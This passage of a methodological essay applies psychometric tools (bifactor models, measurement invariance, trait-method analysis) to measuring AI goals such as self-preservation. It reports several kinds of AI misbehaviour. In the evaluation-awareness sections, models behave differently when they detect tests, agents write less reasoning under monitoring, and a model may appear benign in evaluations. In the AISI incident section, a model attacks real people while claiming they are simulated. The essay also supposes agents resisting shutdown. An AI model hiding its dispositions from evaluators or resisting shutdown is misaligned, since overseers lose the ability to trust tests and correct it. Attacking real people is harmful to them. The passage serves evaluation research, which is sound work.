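Suppose every score has a general loading of .5 and a group loading of .6. The general factor then accounts for .25 of each score's variance, the score's method for .36 and random error for .39. If the team adds the nine scores, each factor contributes the square of its summed loadings to the variance of the total.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
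|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | (9 × .5)² | 20.25 | 60.5% |
| Three method factors | 3 × (3 × .6)² | 9.72 | 29.0% |
| Random error | 9 × .39 | 3.51 | 10.5% |

Researchers summarise such results with four indices:

- **Total omega** is the share of the total's variance that comes from all the factors together, which is 29.97 ÷ 33.48, or .90.
- **Omega hierarchical** is the share that comes from the general factor alone, which is 20.25 ÷ 33.48, or .60.
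- **Explained common variance** is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain in the separate scores, which is .25 ÷ (.25 + .36), or .41.
- **The share of uncontaminated correlations** is the proportion of correlations that pair scores from different groups and so reflect only the general factor. Here it is 27 of 36, or .75.

About a third of the total score's repeatable variance comes from the methods, even though the total looks reliable, with a total omega of .90 and a Cronbach's alpha of .82. Omega hierarchical is higher than the explained common variance because the general factor adds up across all nine scores, while each method factor adds up across only three.

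More questions of the same kind do little to raise omega hierarchical. If the team triples the number of scores within each method, total omega rises to .96 but omega hierarchical only to .65, and adding still more scores within those methods can never raise it above .68. If the team instead spreads the same 27 scores over nine unrelated methods, omega hierarchical rises to .82.

The problem is worse if all nine scores come from one questionnaire. Every pair of scores then correlates at .61, and a one-factor model fits perfectly with a loading of .78 for each score. Total omega is .93, but only 38% of the variance in the total score comes from self-preservation. The team could not discover this low share from its data because it used only one method.

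Some researchers use cutoffs to decide whether a scale is close enough to one-dimensional. *Italian adaptation of the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale (MISS)* applied cutoffs of .60 for explained common variance and .80 for the share of uncontaminated correlations. The scale's values were .47 and .76, below both cutoffs, although the bifactor model fitted well (CFI .98). The invented self-preservation scores would also fall short.

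Computing the indices also requires assuming a bifactor structure. In the invented example, a second-order model fits exactly as well, and so does a model with three correlated factors, which has loadings of .78 and correlations of .41 between the methods. The nine scores could therefore reflect one goal and three method effects, or three separate constructs that correlate at .41. An omega hierarchical of .60 is not evidence for either interpretation.

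### Why good fit is weak evidence

When the loadings are less even, the bifactor model usually fits better. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* compared it with a second-order model on batteries of mental tests, and the bifactor model fitted better in 164 of 166 chi-square comparisons. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the second-order model is a restricted version of the bifactor model and can never have a lower chi-square.

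Murray and Johnson (2013), in *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*, suspected a deeper bias toward the bifactor model. Real data contain many small correlations that no simple model includes. For example, two questionnaire items might share an unusual phrase, or a scenario might also slightly measure a second goal. A bifactor model has a second loading for every score, which can absorb some of these correlations.

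To test the idea, Murray and Johnson simulated 500 subjects from a structure with three factors, with and without small complications such as leftover correlations of .1 between tests. They concluded from the logic and the simulations that comparisons of fit are biased towards the bifactor model. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* reports a similar result for models of mental disorders. Common fit indices favoured a bifactor model even though the simulated data came from correlated factors with minor complications.

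Indices such as RMSEA penalise models for extra parameters, but this doesn't fully correct the bias. Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the complexity of item response theory models*, fitted five models to 1,000 random data sets, drawn evenly from all possible data. Four of the models had the same number of parameters: a bifactor model, an exploratory factor model and two models that classify people by the skills they have mastered. The fifth, a one-factor model, had one more parameter.

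The bifactor and exploratory models tended to fit whatever data they were given. The one-factor model fitted few of the data sets despite its extra parameter, and the two skill models fitted only particular patterns. A model's flexibility therefore depends on the arrangement of its parameters as well as their number. Good fit is strong evidence for a structure only if the structure would have fitted badly had it been wrong.

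Another warning sign is a group factor that vanishes once the general factor is added, much as a method factor can collapse in a trait-method model. The general factor then absorbs whatever that group reliably measures, including any method effect, a problem Eid and colleagues discussed in 2017. In *Construct validity of the German version of the Emotion Reactivity Scale*, for example, the bifactor model fitted the questionnaire much better than a model with three correlated factors (CFI .894 against .767), but only 5 of the 21 items still loaded clearly on their own group factor.

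### Replies and remedies

The bifactor model may also fit better because the second-order model is wrong, as it is when scores in the same group differ in their ratio of general to specific loadings. *On the Distortion of Model Fit in Comparing the Bifactor Model* (2016) similarly argues that this kind of distortion should be expected whenever a constraint is violated and is not unique to bifactor models. This argument supports the fairness of comparing the two models, but it doesn't show that the bifactor model is true.

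The bifactor and second-order models could both be wrong. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* considers networks, in which abilities affect each other directly and no general factor exists. A bifactor model can fit data from a network better than a second-order model does, simply because the bifactor model is more flexible. Goals could also affect each other directly. If an agent resists shutdown to finish its task, scores for the two goals will correlate even without a third property that causes both.

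One remedy is to leave out the group factor for one chosen group, as in Eid's reference-method model, which gives the general factor a clear meaning. *Disentangling the Common Variance of Perfectionistic Strivings and Perfectionistic Concerns* compared this model with an ordinary bifactor model on a German perfectionism questionnaire. The model with a reference group fit only slightly worse, with a CFI of .87 compared with .88 for the ordinary model.

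Researchers can also test a structure in ways that favor flexible models less. They can check how well it predicts data they didn't use to fit it. They can also shuffle the scores among the groups and refit the model. If it still fits well when the groups are meaningless, its original good fit is weak evidence for the real groups.

### A general factor in capability benchmarks

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied both tests to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. They analysed 4,287 submissions, many of them variants of the same base models, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, instruction following and two kinds of reasoning.

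The full set has more than 20,000 questions, too many for one factor model, so the researchers drew small random samples of questions from each benchmark about 400 times. They fitted six structures to each sample: the four in the table above, a version with unrelated benchmark factors and no general factor, and a "correlated bifactor" model whose group factors may correlate. They then randomly reassigned the questions to benchmarks and refitted the models.

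They measured prediction by using each structure to predict answers it had not been fitted to. The AUC is the chance that a correct answer receives a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one, so .5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | RMSEA | RMSEA, shuffled | CFI | CFI, shuffled | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors | .090 | .105 | .344 | .113 | .95 |
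| One factor | .059 | – | .760 | – | .90 |
| Second-order | .054 | .059 | .803 | .778 | .94 |
| Correlated factors | .054 | .059 | .804 | .779 | .73 |
| Bifactor | .049 | .058 | .843 | .797 | .95 |
| Correlated bifactor | .043 | .049 | .886 | .869 | .77 |

The correlated bifactor model had the best RMSEA and CFI but predicted new answers poorly. With shuffled groups, its RMSEA was still .049, the same as the ordinary bifactor model's with the real groups. Its CFI was .126 higher than the one-factor model's with the real groups and still .109 higher with shuffled groups. A team that chose a model by fit alone would have picked one whose advantage in fit came mostly from its flexibility.

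The ordinary bifactor model did better on these tests. Its RMSEA rose to .058 when the groups were shuffled, almost as high as the one-factor model's .059. The CFI results were less favourable, because the model kept nearly half of its advantage over the one-factor model after the shuffling (.037 of .083). Its CFI of .843 was also well below the conventional cutoff of .95, so it left much of the correlation between questions unexplained.

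Predictive accuracy doesn't show which structure is right either. The model with unrelated factors predicted answers as well as the bifactor model did (both .95), although it fitted the correlations far worse than any other structure. A benchmark's own factor can predict answers on that benchmark even if the structure is wrong about how benchmarks relate to each other. The number of parameters also doesn't explain which structures predicted badly. For 30 questions, the correlated-factor model has a total of 45 loadings and factor correlations and the bifactor model has 60 loadings, yet the smaller model predicted much worse. The two structures that predicted badly both estimate correlations between benchmark factors freely, so the cause may be how the software estimated those correlations.

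Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor model because it did reasonably well across all the criteria. Some of the benchmark factors nearly vanished in that model. The reliability of the factor for BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell from .62 in a model with unrelated benchmark factors to .25 when a general factor was included. The reliability of the general knowledge factor fell from .69 to .29, while that of the instruction-following factor fell less, from .84 to .68. The researchers note that bifactor models exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they do so for language models.

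A strong general factor need not be a single ability, because larger language models may do better on many tasks for different reasons. The general factor that Hardy and colleagues found rose steeply and consistently with the number of parameters in the language model, while most benchmark-specific factors barely changed. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also analysed results from the leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor in standard factor models appeared to be a proxy for size. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, that factor disappeared.

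### Is alignment one construct?

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, report a general factor in how language models behave. They tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios, most of which put pressure on the model. In one scenario, a user demands help polishing a pitch for a business that loses money on every customer, and claims more and more impressive credentials when the model objects. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 (the model shows the problem behaviour) to 5 (the model handles the situation ideally).

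Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. The correlations between behaviours averaged .54, and 95% of them were positive. Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. It captured 60.2% of the variance, and the second component captured 7.8%. Cronbach's alpha was .978. Petrova and Burden treat the agreement among these figures as a sign that the single factor is robust.

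Alpha and the first component's share of the variance agree largely because both depend on the average correlation, so neither is independent evidence for one construct. For 37 scores with an average correlation of .54, the formula for alpha gives .978 whatever the pattern of the correlations. If all the correlations were exactly .54, the first component would capture (1 + 36 × .54) ÷ 37, or 55%, of the variance.

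Six separate constructs could produce the same average. If behaviours in the same category correlate at .75 and behaviours in different categories at .50, the categories are distinct constructs that correlate at .67. But the average across all 666 pairs is still .54, and alpha is still .978.

The usual test for the number of components would probably miss these six constructs. It compares each component's eigenvalue (its variance, where one standardised score has a variance of 1) with what random data would produce. The second eigenvalue in the invented case is 2.25, which is below the threshold of 5.34 that Petrova and Burden obtained from random data with only 24 models and 37 behaviours. Their first eigenvalue of 22.28 is far above that threshold, so the common variation is real, but their study had little power to detect smaller components. They acknowledge that having more behaviours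 than models rules out standard checks of sample adequacy and may make the structure unstable.

The share of variance in the first component also depends on how noisy the scores are. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) simulated test results with exactly one underlying factor. The first component captured only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten. They conclude that safety has mainly one dimension, because models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others. Their 61 test subjects were 16 models run with different sampling settings, and the evidence for one dimension was strong on one set of prompts but borderline on another. Refusing harmful requests is also a much narrower range of behaviour than Petrova and Burden studied.

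Using a single scoring method adds another ambiguity. The same judge produced all 37 scores from English conversations, using the same kind of rubric. If it gives higher scores to some quality of writing, such as a careful tone, models with that quality will score higher on every behaviour. The trait-method equation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 80% of the variance in each score is reliable. An average correlation of .54 could then mean that there is no method effect and the behaviours themselves correlate at about .68. It could equally mean that half of the reliable variance comes from the method and the behaviours correlate at only .35 (.40 × .35 + .40 = .54).

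Petrova and Burden checked the judge. Its scores correlated at .84 with people's ratings of 50 conversations, and at .77 and .72 with the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on about 450. An arbitrary quirk of one judge is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the people and the other judges read the same conversations, so a writing style that impresses all of them would still raise every score. The people and Claude also rarely agreed on which failure criteria a response had met (.11 on a scale from 0 to 1).

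Differences between developers are another source of shared variation. The three Claude models ranked first, second and fourth, and the three Mistral models took the last three places. A company that invests heavily in safety training is likely to work on honesty, manipulation and privacy together, so its models will improve on all of them even if each behaviour depends on something different inside the network. Strauss and Preacher show that data from subjects in distinct groups can appear to have a bifactor structure when researchers ignore the grouping. Petrova and Burden mention shared training as a possible explanation, but they also suggest that training one behaviour may improve others. Their correlations can't establish whether it does, so researchers would have to train a model on one behaviour and test whether the others change.

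General capability could raise the scores together too. For the 19 models with a published score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of benchmark results, the general component correlated with capability at .72. Petrova and Burden conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in alignment. With 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about .39 to .88, so the explained share could be between 16% and 78%. Some of the unexplained variance must be random error.

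Self-preservation is the only one of the 37 behaviours with a negative loading on the first component (−.113). In the example Petrova and Burden give of their scoring rubric, a user asks whether the model would want its kill switch removed, and a model scores 5 if it clearly supports keeping the switch. A high score therefore means less self-preservation, so the negative loading means that models with better scores on the other behaviours were slightly *more* self-preserving. Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way, as meaning that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves.

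The loading is too small to support either reading. With 24 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.49 to .30. The component accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the self-preservation scores, so a model's general alignment score in this study gives almost no information about its self-preservation score. Avoiding self-preferential bias, a related behaviour that the study defines as "bias toward own continuation", had a loading of .50. The way of asking may explain part of the difference, since the kill-switch question is about what the model wants and so resembles a questionnaire item.

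## Measurement invariance across contexts and models

The factor models described so far assume that the relationship between a score and the goal it measures is the same wherever researchers collect the score. This assumption, which psychologists call measurement invariance, fails if, for example, a model answers questions about shutdown more cautiously whenever the prompt looks like a test. Psychologists developed tests of invariance to check whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups of people, such as speakers of different languages.

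### Four levels of invariance

The psychologist William Meredith defined measurement invariance in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, write the definition as:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

Here *X* is the score, *ξ* is the construct, *g* is a group and *F* is the distribution of scores. Subjects with the same level of the construct must have the same distribution of scores in every group. For language models, the groups can be families of models or contexts, such as ordinary jobs and obvious tests.

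Researchers usually test the condition with a linear equation:

score = intercept + loading × construct + random error

The intercept is the expected score when the construct is at zero. In the examples below, zero is the average level across models. One unit of the construct is one standard deviation. Each level of invariance requires more parts of the equation to be equal across groups.

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
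|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores load on which factors | Whether the goals have the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relations, such as how strongly self-preservation goes with seeking approval |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The spread and correlations of raw scores, which random error affects |

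Meredith's definition requires the strict level, because extra random error in one group changes the distribution of its scores. Answers on a five-point scale need a slightly different test, in which the thresholds (the points at which a respondent moves from one answer to the next) must match across groups. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires this before researchers compare the scores of people and language models, and says that comparisons between models, model versions or sets of prompts may need it too.

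### How an unchanged goal can produce different scores

Suppose a scenario that measures self-preservation gives scores from 1 to 5, with an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of .6. When the prompt looks like a test, every model behaves more cautiously and the intercept drops by .8, but no model's self-preservation changes. The table gives three models' expected scores in this case and in one where the loading falls instead.

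| Self-preservation | Ordinary prompt | Test-like prompt, intercept .8 lower | Test-like prompt, loading .2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

With the lower intercept, a team that assumed invariance would divide the drop of .8 by the loading of .6 and conclude that self-preservation had fallen by 1.33 standard deviations. A multitrait-multimethod matrix would not reveal the shift, because the shift is the same for every model.

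With the lower loading, the average stays at 3.0, but the gap between the first and last models shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4. The team might conclude that the models become more alike when tested. The score's covariance with every other measure of the goal also falls by two-thirds, so real relations between goals would look weaker.

The factor pattern can also change between contexts. Suppose six scenarios each load .7 on one self-preservation factor in ordinary prompts, so every pair correlates at .49. Three scenarios require the agent to resist openly, and the other three let it resist unnoticed. If test-like prompts make models avoid only open resistance, the two sets could form separate factors that correlate at .2. Pairs within a set would still correlate at .49, but pairs across sets at only .10. A total score over all six scenarios would no longer measure a single goal.

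Large shifts in level do occur in tests of language models. In *GYROval*, 20 models chose between two defensible courses of action in scenarios about cultural values. Their ranking held across roles and topics, but their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Either a shift in intercepts or a real change in values that affected all the models would produce this pattern. Rankings were less stable in a study by Trhlik and colleagues, cited in *GYROval*, of nine models in five deployment contexts. Agreement between the rankings averaged .66 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranged from .36 to .90 for individual traits.

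### Testing the levels in order

To test invariance, researchers fit a series of nested models, each adding equality constraints to the one before. Suppose a team runs the six scenarios on 200 language models, once with ordinary prompts and once with test-like prompts. The resulting 12 scores have 12 averages, 12 variances and 66 covariances, 90 observed values in total. The results below, including the baseline χ² of 1,066 with 66 degrees of freedom, are invented.

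| Model | Parameters | Degrees of freedom | χ² | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 43 | 47 | 67 | .980 | .046 |
| Metric | 38 | 52 | 75 | .977 | .047 |
| Scalar | 33 | 57 | 117 | .940 | .073 |
| Scalar, with one intercept free | 34 | 56 | 81 | .975 | .047 |

Making the six loadings equal across contexts saves five parameters rather than six, because the program can then estimate the difference in the construct's spread. Equal intercepts likewise let it estimate the difference in the construct's average.

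Researchers usually judge each step by how much the fit indices worsen. Cheung and Rensvold proposed in 2002 that a drop in CFI of more than .01 counts against invariance. Chen recommended in 2007 combining a CFI drop of .010 with an RMSEA rise of .015 for samples above 300, and a CFI drop of .005 with an RMSEA rise of .010 for smaller or uneven samples. These cut-offs come from simulations of separate groups, so they are only a rough guide when the same language models are tested in two contexts.

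In the example, constraining the loadings to be equal lowers the CFI by only .003. Constraining the intercepts as well lowers it by another .037 and raises the RMSEA by .026, so scalar invariance fails. The team can then look for the scenario responsible and let its intercept differ between contexts, an approach called partial invariance that Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén introduced in 1989. With one intercept free, the fit returns almost to its previous level, and the other five scenarios determine the estimated change in self-preservation. A common rule of thumb requires at least two scores per factor with equal loadings and intercepts. Searching for an intercept to free can pick one that differs only by chance, so the team should check its choice on new data.

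Researchers can also test one item at a time for differential item functioning, a difference between groups in how subjects with the same level of the construct respond to an item. When a scenario has only two outcomes, they can use logistic regression:

log-odds of resisting = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × score on the other scenarios + *b*₂ × context + *b*₃ × score × context

A non-zero *b*₂ is like a changed intercept, and a non-zero *b*₃ is like a changed loading. Suppose 40% of models with the same score on the other scenarios resist in ordinary prompts, but only 15% resist in test-like ones. The odds of resisting fall from .67 to .18, a large difference for models that otherwise look equally self-preserving.

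The same 200 models were measured in both contexts, so their scores in the two contexts are not independent. The analysis in the table therefore includes all 12 scores at once. It allows the two contexts' factors to correlate, and it allows each scenario's error in one context to correlate with its error in the other, because a scenario's quirks recur. Treating the two sets of scores as independent can also hide a real change. Suppose 25 models have scores with a standard deviation of 1 in each context and a correlation of .8 between contexts. The standard error of the average change is then .13, but a formula for independent groups gives .28. An average drop of .4 would be statistically significant with the correct standard error but not with the larger one.

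In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 language models answered human questionnaires under three instructions: a neutral one, one to answer as a typical human, and one to answer as themselves using functional counterparts of human experiences. Because each model answered under all three, an invariance test across the instructions would have to link each model's three sets of answers.

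### Shifts that pass the test

An invariance test can't detect a shift in intercepts that is proportional to the loadings, because a change in the goal would shift the scores in the same way. Suppose all six scenarios have a loading of .6, and their intercepts fall by .8 when the AI recognises that it is being tested. A drop of 1.33 in self-preservation would also lower every score by .8, so the scalar model fits perfectly and the estimated goal is weaker, even though the goal itself hasn't changed.

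Partial invariance has a related weakness. If scores fall by .8 in three scenarios and stay the same in the other three, perhaps self-preservation is unchanged and recognition of the test lowered the intercepts of the first three. But self-preservation could also have fallen by 1.33 while the intercepts of the other three rose by .8. Both accounts fit the scores equally well, so the team has to decide on other grounds which scenarios to trust.

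### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is currently the most serious threat to invariance between evaluations and ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes it as models recognising when they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

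A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% does not measure how much the scores changed. The high rate also makes it hard to compare episodes with and without such thoughts, because only eight in every 200 lack them, and those eight might be unusual in other ways.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses a narrower criterion. Its reviewers look at the model's internal activity for signs that it treats the situation as a test and lets this influence a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met the criterion, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Invariance depends on this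 effect, so a model that notices every test but behaves the same anyway would be more invariant than one that notices few tests but changes completely when it does.

Questionnaires provide some evidence of an effect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* summarises a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' self-reports shifted towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items. The shift was larger in more capable models. The proposed explanation is that the models implicitly detected that they were being evaluated. The study measured personality in models that are now old, but a shift of that size could easily hide a difference in goals.

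Monitoring can also change the evidence available for scoring goals. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技), reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. A team that scored goals from written reasoning would then have less text to score in that context, whatever the agents' goals were.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could appear benign in an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. If all its behavioural scores fell together, the change would look like a genuinely weaker goal in an invariance test.

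### Human personality tests given to language models

In 2023, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues tested invariance between people and three language models using the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. According to the summary in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the models agreed with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, a response bias of up to 1.5 scale points. The items did not form the five groups found in people, and the fit indices CFI and RMSEA were far from acceptable even where Cronbach's alpha looked good. Invariance therefore failed even at the configural level, so differences in average scores had no clear meaning.

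Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". It loaded .60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people but only .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. They conclude that the item can't measure the personality of language models, either because the item is flawed or because these models don't have such a trait.

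A weakness of the comparison is that all 100 runs came from one model. If GPT-4's open-mindedness was the same in every run, the differences between runs were mostly sampling noise, and even a good item could have a low loading. The researchers also had to exclude 18 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. But they report that invariance also failed when they increased the variation by giving the model different characters to play or choosing its first answer at random.

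Newer tests have had more mixed results. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people with "digital twins", which are language models given information about a person and meant to answer as that person would. When the twins received only demographic information, Big Five items grouped the same way for twins based on Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b as they did for people. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, the researchers had to remove several items, including all four reverse-keyed agreeableness items. When the twins instead received results from experiments on heuristics and biases, those based on Qwen failed configural invariance outright.

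These results concern how well a model imitates differences between people, so they do not show whether a questionnaire measures the model's own traits. They do suggest that invariance depends on the model and the prompt, and that one successful test would not justify using the same questionnaire on other models.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) points out that human data often fail invariance tests too, especially across populations, and calls the tests' use as indicators of a model's ability "both trivial and irrelevant". This objection is reasonable if researchers only want to know how convincingly a model plays a character. It doesn't help a team that wants to compare average scores, because average scores from human questionnaires that fail the tests can't be reliably compared either.

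Invariance can also fail between language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues use MMLU as an example, a knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions will raise its average score, but it would be odd to say that its general intelligence had risen. Similarly, training a model on published shutdown scenarios could lower its scores on those scenarios, perhaps without changing how it behaves in new ones.

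### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Researchers who compare countries disagree about how much a failed test matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, argue that failures often come from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. The variance of a yes/no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who say yes. This is .25 when half say yes and about .05 when 5% do. Covariances also shrink, so loadings can differ between two countries even if people in both understand the question the same way. Welzel and colleagues also found that non-invariance did not weaken the expected relations between countries' average scores and other variables.

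The point about arithmetic applies to agents. If half of all models resist shutdown in ordinary prompts and 5% resist in test-like ones, the loadings may change simply because resistance varies so little in the test-like prompts.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) go further in *Why Full, Partial, or Approximate Measurement Invariance Are Not a Prerequisite for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*. They argue that a difference in how one item behaves may be a relevant part of the difference between groups. Partial invariance in effect removes such an item from the comparison of averages, so what the construct includes depends on a statistical test. If the scenario with the free intercept in the invented results were the only one in which deletion is permanent, leaving it out would remove an important part of self-preservation from the comparison.

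In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, a reply to Welzel and colleagues, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) argue that central arguments of the critique are conceptually and statistically wrong, and that ignoring non-invariance can lead to false conclusions. Agreement with outside variables is weak protection against such errors. If more capable models recognise tests more often and therefore hide their self-preservation better, their scores would correlate with capability. A team might take that correlation as a sign that the measure works, even though bias produced it.

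Whether measures of models' goals need invariance depends on the claim. An average over six scenarios can fairly summarise how often agents resisted in those scenarios, whatever the factor loadings are. But to claim that the underlying goal is weaker in one context than in another, researchers need scalar invariance for at least some of the scores, or a defensible assumption in its place.

### Whether the measure or the goal changed

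Failed invariance shows that scores do not mean the same thing in both contexts, but it does not show whether the measure or the goal changed. Suppose an agent resists shutdown during real tasks but cooperates in obvious tests. It may have the same goal in both contexts and conceal it in the tests. Or its goal may apply only to shutdowns with real consequences, not simulated ones.

A security incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's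 behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

If the model really believed this, its attacks would be poor evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The case also shows that a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better, so researchers can't just correct every evaluation score by the same amount.

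Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is improved training, which would mean the disposition to attack has weakened. The other is that the newer models detected that they were being evaluated, in which case the disposition could be as strong as before.

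## Telling a method factor from a second construct

When questionnaires, scenarios and activation readouts agree only partly about a goal, each score has a repeatable part that is specific to its method. Researchers can interpret this part as a distortion or as a second construct. Correlations rarely show which interpretation is right, because both lead to the same equations.

### Two explanations with identical fit

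Suppose a team measures self-preservation by three methods in many models, averages away the random error, and finds that every pair of methods correlates at .30. The methods may measure three different constructs that correlate at .30. Or they may all measure one goal, each with a loading of .55, while the other 70% of each score's variance is specific to the method. The second explanation also predicts correlations of .30, because the correlation between two methods would be the product of their loadings (.55 × .55).

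Both explanations use three parameters to reproduce three correlations, so both fit perfectly. Testing more AI models would make the figure of .30 more precise but wouldn't favour either explanation. Adding more scores per method wouldn't favour either one, because the correlated-factor and second-order models would still fit equally well.

The correlations among three methods can sometimes rule out a single shared goal. Suppose the scenarios correlate at .50 with both the questionnaire and the probe, but the questionnaire and the probe correlate at only .10. If a single goal explained all three correlations, the squared loading of the scenarios would have to be .50 × .50 ÷ .10 = 2.5. It can't exceed 1, so the methods must share more than one thing. But even when a single goal fits the correlations, three separate constructs fit them too.

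### What further goals add

If the team measures several goals, it can check whether a method adds the same thing to all the scores, as the questionnaire largely did in the invented matrix. The choice of goals can also help to identify what the method adds. A tendency to agree should raise agreement with every statement, including one about preferring short answers. A tendency to give safe-looking answers should lower agreement with "I want to keep running" but have little effect on the statement about short answers.

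However, measuring more goals doesn't remove the basic ambiguity. In the invented matrix, three goals and method effects produced correlations of .36 between scores that share only a goal, .43 between scores that share only a method, and .07 between scores that share neither. The same correlations could arise without method effects if the nine scores measured nine constructs, such as claiming to want to survive and acting to survive. These constructs would have to correlate at .50 when they concern the same goal, .60 when the same method measures them, and .10 otherwise. Multiplying these values by the reliability of .72 gives .36, .43 and .07.

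### One tester's error is another's trait

Campbell and Fiske accepted that the line between trait and method depends on the researcher's purpose. An "unwanted response set for one tester may be a trait for another", they wrote, giving the tendency to agree and the tendency to take extreme positions as examples. ("Response set" is an older name for response bias.)

They also showed that, in the same data, what is treated as a trait can instead be treated as a method, and vice versa. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike published correlations between parts of a social intelligence test and parts of a mental alertness test, both of which covered memory, comprehension and vocabulary. If social intelligence is a trait, its three parts should correlate with one another. They correlated at .23 to .31, against baseline correlations of .29 to .40, so the data showed no sign of a separate social intelligence.

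Campbell and Fiske then treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the two methods. The validity values became .31 for memory, .48 for comprehension and .47 for vocabulary, and the last two now exceeded every baseline value. The baseline correlations are the same in both arrangements, which is why they considered comparisons with those correlations the most generally useful.

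Marsh and colleagues build on this idea, objecting that most factor models treat the method as subordinate to the trait or as a source of error. They propose giving method and trait equal standing. Occasions, raters and instruments can each be worth studying in their own right. Researchers may still treat the method as a nuisance when that suits their aim.

Suppose some models consistently describe themselves as harmless and content, but only in questionnaires. A team that wants to know whether an agent will block its own shutdown should treat this tendency as method error and try to remove it. But if a team is studying how chatbots describe themselves to people, this tendency is what it wants to measure.

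A method factor can have equal standing in the analysis and still be unimportant, though. In the data of Marsh and colleagues, the second dimension was the school subject, and mathematics clearly differs from biology. But a questionnaire factor could be a rich pattern of self-description or just a preference for high numbers, and researchers need evidence from outside the matrix to tell which.

### Four further tests

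| Test of the factor | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does it predict new behaviour outside its method? | It matters beyond the method | It may be confined to the method, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong behaviour |
| Does it survive a change of format? | A habit tied to one wording or scale can't explain it | It probably reflects the format |
| Does an intervention affect it differently from other factors? | The factors have at least partly separate causes | They may share a cause, or the intervention may have been too broad |
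| Does it recover a goal that researchers trained into a model? | The measure can detect that goal | The measure is insensitive, or the training failed |

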